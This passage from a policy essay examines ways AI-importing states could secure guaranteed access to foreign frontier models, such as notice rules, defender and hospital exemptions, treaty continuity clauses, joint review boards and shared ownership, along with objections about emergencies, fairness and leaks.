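Washington's past demands suggest that some Chinese ties are riskier than others. G42 had to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the August letter was about joining China's initiatives. Officials have made no comparable public demand over a foreign government's copy of Chinese model weights, which needs no Chinese staff, network equipment or continuing contract. If an American official objects, a stored copy is also much easier to replace than a national cloud built by Huawei.

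Governments can avoid most of the problem by building on other open models. Of the 25 national model projects that disclose their base, 14 use Meta's Llama, and France's Mistral and Google's open models are also common. In mid-2026, however, these models were weaker than the best Chinese open models at the hardest security work. A reasonable compromise is to use an American or European open model for everyday work and keep Kimi K3 on isolated machines, where security staff can use it to test their networks.

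Washington may object to its partners becoming more independent by any means. In February CNAS (2026) warned that partners were hedging against American policy in ways that might be incompatible with what the administration was prepared to offer. By August its analysts were advising Washington to accept the hedging, because even close allies would refuse to depend wholly on American technology. They also recommended helping partners build their own capacity with American products and making access more predictable. An ally that buys Nvidia chips to run its own models fits that advice.

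## Could partner status become a right instead of a favour?

A fallback limits the damage when a country loses a foreign model, but it does not make the loss less likely. To reduce that risk, the country would need a claim to access that officials in the producer state could not cancel at will. The producer would have to meet set conditions before cutting a partner off, and face consequences if it ignored them. No importing state has either for frontier models. Proposals to provide these protections range from a published rulebook to joint ownership of the models, and those that give more to the partner generally also require more of the producer.

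### Published criteria and notice

Woodward and Rogoyski want importing states, alone or in groups, to negotiate standing assurances like those that governments already seek for energy and defence supplies. They would start with published criteria for any restriction and consultation with partners before it takes effect. For example, the Commerce Department could commit to restricting a model already on sale abroad only if government testers have used it to produce a working attack of a stated severity. It could also promise allies fourteen days' notice unless attackers are already using the technique. A Danish ministry could then ask its supplier how the model did on that test, and would have two weeks to switch to its backup.

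The United States would give up the ability to cut off access by surprise, and the influence it gets from foreign customers not knowing what might trigger a cutoff. It would gain a procedure that its officials lack. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that Washington has no trusted, standard way to judge the security risks of a frontier model and no proportionate remedy when it finds a problem. American developers and their customers would benefit from a rule as much as foreigners would, so this is probably the easiest proposal to get through Congress.

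A later administration could easily drop the criteria. An agency can amend its own rule, and BIS needed only an announcement to stop enforcing the Diffusion rule. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts most decisions made under it from the usual court review of federal agencies. Criteria set by an act of Congress would be harder to drop.

A purely political promise might still have some value. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reports that G7 members have kept 74 percent of their summit commitments on AI and quantum computing, and the United States 76 percent. But most summit commitments are easy to keep, whereas a promise to give notice would matter only when an official badly wanted to break it.

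### Exemptions agreed in advance

*Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access", which would give defenders AI cyber abilities in ways that keep them ahead of attackers. Low-risk tools would go to as many defenders as possible, while riskier ones would be released under controls, to the most important defenders first. Refusal would be the default for the most dangerous models, but defenders would still have a way to get access.

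Commerce's June order also shut out cyber defenders from partner countries, as Chatham House pointed out. An exemption agreed in advance would prevent that, and it could be modelled on Lutnick's second letter, with its annex of named organisations. The Danish and American governments could draw up a similar list before any crisis, including Denmark's cyber agency, grid operator and largest banks. An essay in War on the Rocks, an American security magazine, proposes verified access for qualified defenders, with auditable logs and a fast way to admit more people during a major incident. The proposal covers only American defenders, but the same checks would work for Danish ones.

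Governments have a reason to help choose the partners. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that Glasswing started with 12 large technology firms and that operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved. Developers also lack the classified intelligence that shows who is under attack. IAPS uses these points to argue for a larger American government role, but they apply equally to allied governments, whose agencies know which of their own water companies are vulnerable.

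Hospitals need a different exemption. The hospital in Eindhoven has no use for Mythos and only wants to keep the ordinary model that drafts its letters. The UN Security Council set a precedent in December 2022 when it exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all its sanctions programmes, and the US Treasury soon added matching permissions to its own programmes. A similar permission for hospitals would also have to cover the Dutch software supplier and the cloud company, because the hospital would lose the model if either were cut off.

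Washington could no longer impose a complete ban and would have to trust its partners' vetting. In return, a flaw that a Danish engineer finds in widely used software gets fixed for American users too. The idea would also have supporters at home, such as the security experts who protested the June order. More than 100 American and allied experts signed their open letter, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*.

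The exemption would be easy to revoke, since Lutnick kept the right to change his list at any time. But Anthropic cut off all its users in June because it could not sort them by nationality. If it had already verified a list of allied hospitals, it could have kept serving them, and an official who wanted them cut off would have had to say so. But the same verification would also make selective cutoffs easier.

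### Continuity clauses in treaties

Woodward and Rogoyski also want the packages of chips, cloud services and models that producers sell abroad to include "enforceable continuity guarantees" and fallback purchase rights. Suppose Poland buys such a package for ten years. The United States could promise to give twelve months' notice before restricting the models in it. If it broke that promise, Poland would have the right to buy a copy of the weights and run it in its own data centres for the rest of the ten years.

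Governments have made comparable arrangements for other goods. Members of the International Energy Agency must hold oil stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports, and have agreed to share supplies in a severe shortage. The Pentagon has non-binding security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen partners, under which each side can ask the other to put its urgent defence orders first. A country cannot store a year's worth of a model's answers as it stores oil, so the closest substitute for a stockpile is the right to buy the model's weights.

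Trade treaties are a weak place for such a clause, because they normally let a government set aside its obligations on security grounds. In 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected the American claim that national security justified tariffs on steel and aluminium. The United States kept the tariffs and appealed to the organization's Appellate Body, which had no judges because Washington had blocked their appointment. A continuity clause would therefore need a narrower security exception and a penalty that the partner could impose without waiting for a court.

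A well-chosen penalty discourages casual cutoffs without preventing urgent ones. In the invented figures from the bargaining example, the producer lost 5 by cutting off one importer. If the treaty let the importer suspend payments or services worth 30 in response, the loss would rise to 35. Officials who feared damage worth 30 from foreign access would then look for a milder measure, but officials who feared damage worth 100 would still cut the importer off.

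A producer might accept such terms to win long contracts against a rival. Scott and Pan, writing days before the June order, advised Washington to present itself as a reliable supplier rather than a superior one, and to plan with its allies to keep services running in a crisis. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) warns that siding with a superpower does not by itself guarantee access to its best models in an emergency. A government that is about to align its export controls or remove Chinese equipment should therefore ask for the clause first, while it still has something to offer. For Australia, the United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI. Here's why* ranks influencing how Washington shares models above trying to build one.

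A treaty between governments would still not oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to keep selling a model. The developer would have to sign too.

### Joint review boards

A joint review board of officials from the producer and its partners would examine the evidence for a restriction. Commerce could still act alone in an emergency, but it would have to show the board its evidence within, say, three days. The board would then recommend whether to continue, narrow or end the restriction.

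Some of the necessary institutions already exist. The British and American testing institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 seven days after Moonshot unveiled the model. If they had worked as quickly on Fable, they could have reported well before access returned on the nineteenth day. A board could take its common measurements from the shared standards and test results that Scott and Pan propose, and the security working group planned under the San Francisco Declaration could host a trial.

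The United States would no longer be the only judge of the danger, and would have to show foreign officials some classified material. It accepted something similar in the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994 it reviewed sensitive exports to the Soviet bloc with its allies in a committee called COCOM, where any member could block an exception to the controls. It agreed to this because controls on American goods were useless if European factories sold the same things. The same reasoning applies to Dutch chipmaking machines now, so it would be fair to give a seat on the board to countries that copy American controls.

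COCOM let its members veto sales, but partners today would want a say over restrictions. An American administration is unlikely to let foreign officials overrule it on those. An advisory board could only publish its disagreement, though that would have been awkward for the Commerce Department in June, when it gave no public reasons.

### Shared ownership

Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI would build frontier models together. They would order the next generation of chips in advance, build a pilot cluster, train a model on it and expand if that worked. The partnership is modelled on the F-35 fighter programme, which sorted partner countries into three tiers by how much they paid. A country's tier affected how much technology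 it received, which contracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft.

Washington would share access to the models but keep almost all of its control. Belfield considers decisions by consensus, by majority and by votes weighted by contribution, and finds that each could leave the United States outvoted or the project deadlocked. He expects the American government to make the main decisions and consult the others. The computers would be in the United States, under American security.

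Belfield argues that Washington might agree because it would share the cost, gain its allies' chips, talent and energy, and seem less threatening to rivals than if it worked alone. He compares the partnership with a private project and a purely American one on seven qualities, and ranks it best on five, including legitimacy and safety, and worst on feasibility. The cost argument has weakened since he wrote. American private investment in AI reached $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, so developers have not needed money from allied governments. The resource argument is stronger, because the United States still cannot make the best chips without Taiwan and the Netherlands.

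Part-ownership protects a partner only if the partner holds something the others cannot take away. Turkey paid $1.4 billion for F-35s that are still in storage in the United States. Belfield recalls that Britain and Canada gave scientists and research to the Manhattan Project, but that the United States denied them access to the atomic bomb after the war. He points out that allies could withdraw from an AI partnership, but by then they would already have spent their money on a building in Texas.

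A copy of the weights in the partner's country would be better protection. Belfield also discusses chips that start a large training run only after every party has approved it with a cryptographic signature. His purpose is to make stolen chips useless, but the feature would also give each partner a veto over new models. A veto could not restore a partner's access to an existing model, but the threat of using it could discourage the others from excluding that partner.

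Countries that import AI could also form a partnership without a country that builds frontier systems. Uppsala University (2026) suggests that a few countries begin by sharing costs and decisions, with Sweden contributing low-carbon power, researchers and finance. Members would have guaranteed access to the partnership's own models and a say in how it trained them. This comes closest to a real right, because no outside government could revoke that access. But the models would be weaker, and the partnership would probably train them on Nvidia chips that need American permission. Belfield thinks a rival allied project might at least persuade Washington to include its allies properly, though he doubts that Japan, South Korea or Taiwan would risk losing American protection for it.

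### Would binding promises be dangerous?

Officials who oppose guarantees can argue that some models let foreign users do serious harm, that nobody may notice this until after release, and that a delay of even a few hours in responding then matters. They can add that a binding promise of access would cause such a delay, so a responsible government should not make one.

The claim about harm is sound for models like Mythos, as British and American tests of browser attacks showed. So is the claim about late discovery, since Amazon's researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards after the model had gone on sale. It is less clear that hours mattered in that case, because Commerce never published its evidence and Anthropic disputed the danger.

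A promise of access need not slow the first response. Each of the proposals can include an emergency power to suspend access at once, after which officials would have to give reasons. A promise can also limit the scope of a suspension. Officials could order a developer to block one kind of request, stop new accounts or cap bulk use, while existing hospital and bank customers kept their access. Rasser complains that Washington has no option between leaving a model alone and forcing it offline, and rules like these would provide some.

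Part of the objection still holds. The best evidence of a threat may be an intercepted message that no ally can see, in which case the partner would have to take the producer's word. An emergency power can also become routine if officials keep renewing it, so a clause would need a limit on renewals.

### Would a club be fair?

A guarantee for partners could leave most of the world worse off in two ways. Outsiders would lack the best tools against attackers who might have them, and they would have to live under rules that only members had written. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, makes the first point about companies in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, arguing that restricted access can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. On rule-making, a UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries belonged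 to none of seven prominent international AI initiatives.

The club could put direct pressure on outsiders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a plan for an international organisation to certify states that meet its standards. Certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so a country that rejected the standards would lose some of that trade.

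Defenders of a club reply that it can stay open to anyone who meets its conditions. Belfield proposes an agreement under which any state could import advanced chips once an international agency had confirmed its safeguards, and a state that failed could fix the problem and reapply. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes a single treaty-based developer with broad membership and a small group of vetted researchers, with the benefits shared among all members. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests a body that would buy or build AI systems and supply them to societies that cannot afford their own.

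These designs answer part of the complaint, and defenders can fairly add that the present system already excludes most countries without published conditions. But open membership is of little use to Malawi if it requires guarded data centres and trained inspectors that the country cannot pay for. Belfield notes that critics could attack his chip agreement as they attack the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for dividing states into those that may hold a dangerous technology and those that may not. The five nuclear powers promised in that treaty to negotiate disarmament, and more than fifty years later they all still have nuclear weapons. Poorer states have reason to ask for their share of the benefits at the start instead of a promise of it later.

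### Would more partners mean more leaks?

Every partner adds people and buildings from which something could leak, so the total risk grows with membership, and nobody can recall stolen weights. If, for illustration, each partner that holds a copy has a 2 percent chance of losing it in a year, the chance that at least one copy leaks is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent, with ten partners and about 40 percent with 25.

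The arithmetic is right, but it applies only to partners that hold weights. A Danish bank that sends questions to a model in Virginia has no weights for a thief to copy. Most of the proposals offer only this kind of access. Shared ownership and the right to buy weights do involve copies, so they suit a few partners with very good security.

Models could well be stolen from the developers themselves. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, warned in October that the leading developers' defences would not stop a hostile state from taking their models, according to Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. Copies held abroad would still add to the risk. If a developer had a 20 percent chance of losing the weights, sharing them with ten partners that each had a 2 percent chance would raise the total to about 35 percent.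 But if Irving is right, a joint project with military-grade security might protect a model better than its developer does now. Belfield warns that this would involve intrusive vetting, windowless rooms and limits on travel that many researchers would refuse.

Guaranteed access to chips could reduce smuggling, because a country that can lose a valuable right has a reason to police its ports. Governments that have watched Singapore cooperate without a reward may want such a right before they cooperate too.

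### What states outside the club ask for

Governments unlikely to become trusted partners have mostly asked for the means to build and use AI themselves and for a say in its rules, while few have asked for a place on an American list. African governments meeting in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion fund for AI on the continent. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, said governance was also about "ensuring access to all, especially in the Global South". President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil told the UN General Assembly in 2024 that AI was producing an "oligopoly of knowledge". In July 2025 the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, South Africa, Indonesia and China, said global rules should "address the needs of all countries, including those of the Global South".

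These statements all predate the June 2026 cutoff and come from parties with different interests. India has since joined Pax Silica, so it is no longer fully an outsider. China produces frontier models and benefits when others resent American controls. In 2024 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution, with more than 140 co-sponsors, that called for helping developing countries build AI capacity and for a non-discriminatory business environment.

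In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI governance, as UN Today notes. Every member state can take part in the dialogue, which gives Malawi a voice it lacks in the G7. But neither body can order a producer to supply anyone. The United States was one of two countries that voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has asked for a $3 billion fund to build basic AI capacity in poorer countries. At 2026 prices, that would pay for about one frontier-sized cluster, or many smaller ones running open models.

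Some analysts think outsiders should not seek guarantees at all. ORF Middle East, a think tank, wants middle powers to build their policies around exit options rather than selection, so that they can change suppliers if one becomes unreliable. This suits governments that can afford two suppliers and staff who understand both, but many cannot.

An exemption for hospitals could cover outsiders at little risk to anyone. Woodward and Rogoyski want producer and importing states to agree on emergency exemptions for users and defenders, and to show restraint in using access as a weapon. They suggest starting among like-minded states, but an exemption based on use need not be limited to members. The Security Council's exemption for humanitarian aid, for example, applies in countries under UN sanctions. A clinic in Lusaka that drafts letters with a model on general sale poses no more danger than the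 hospital in Eindhoven, even if Zambia has not signed a partner agreement.
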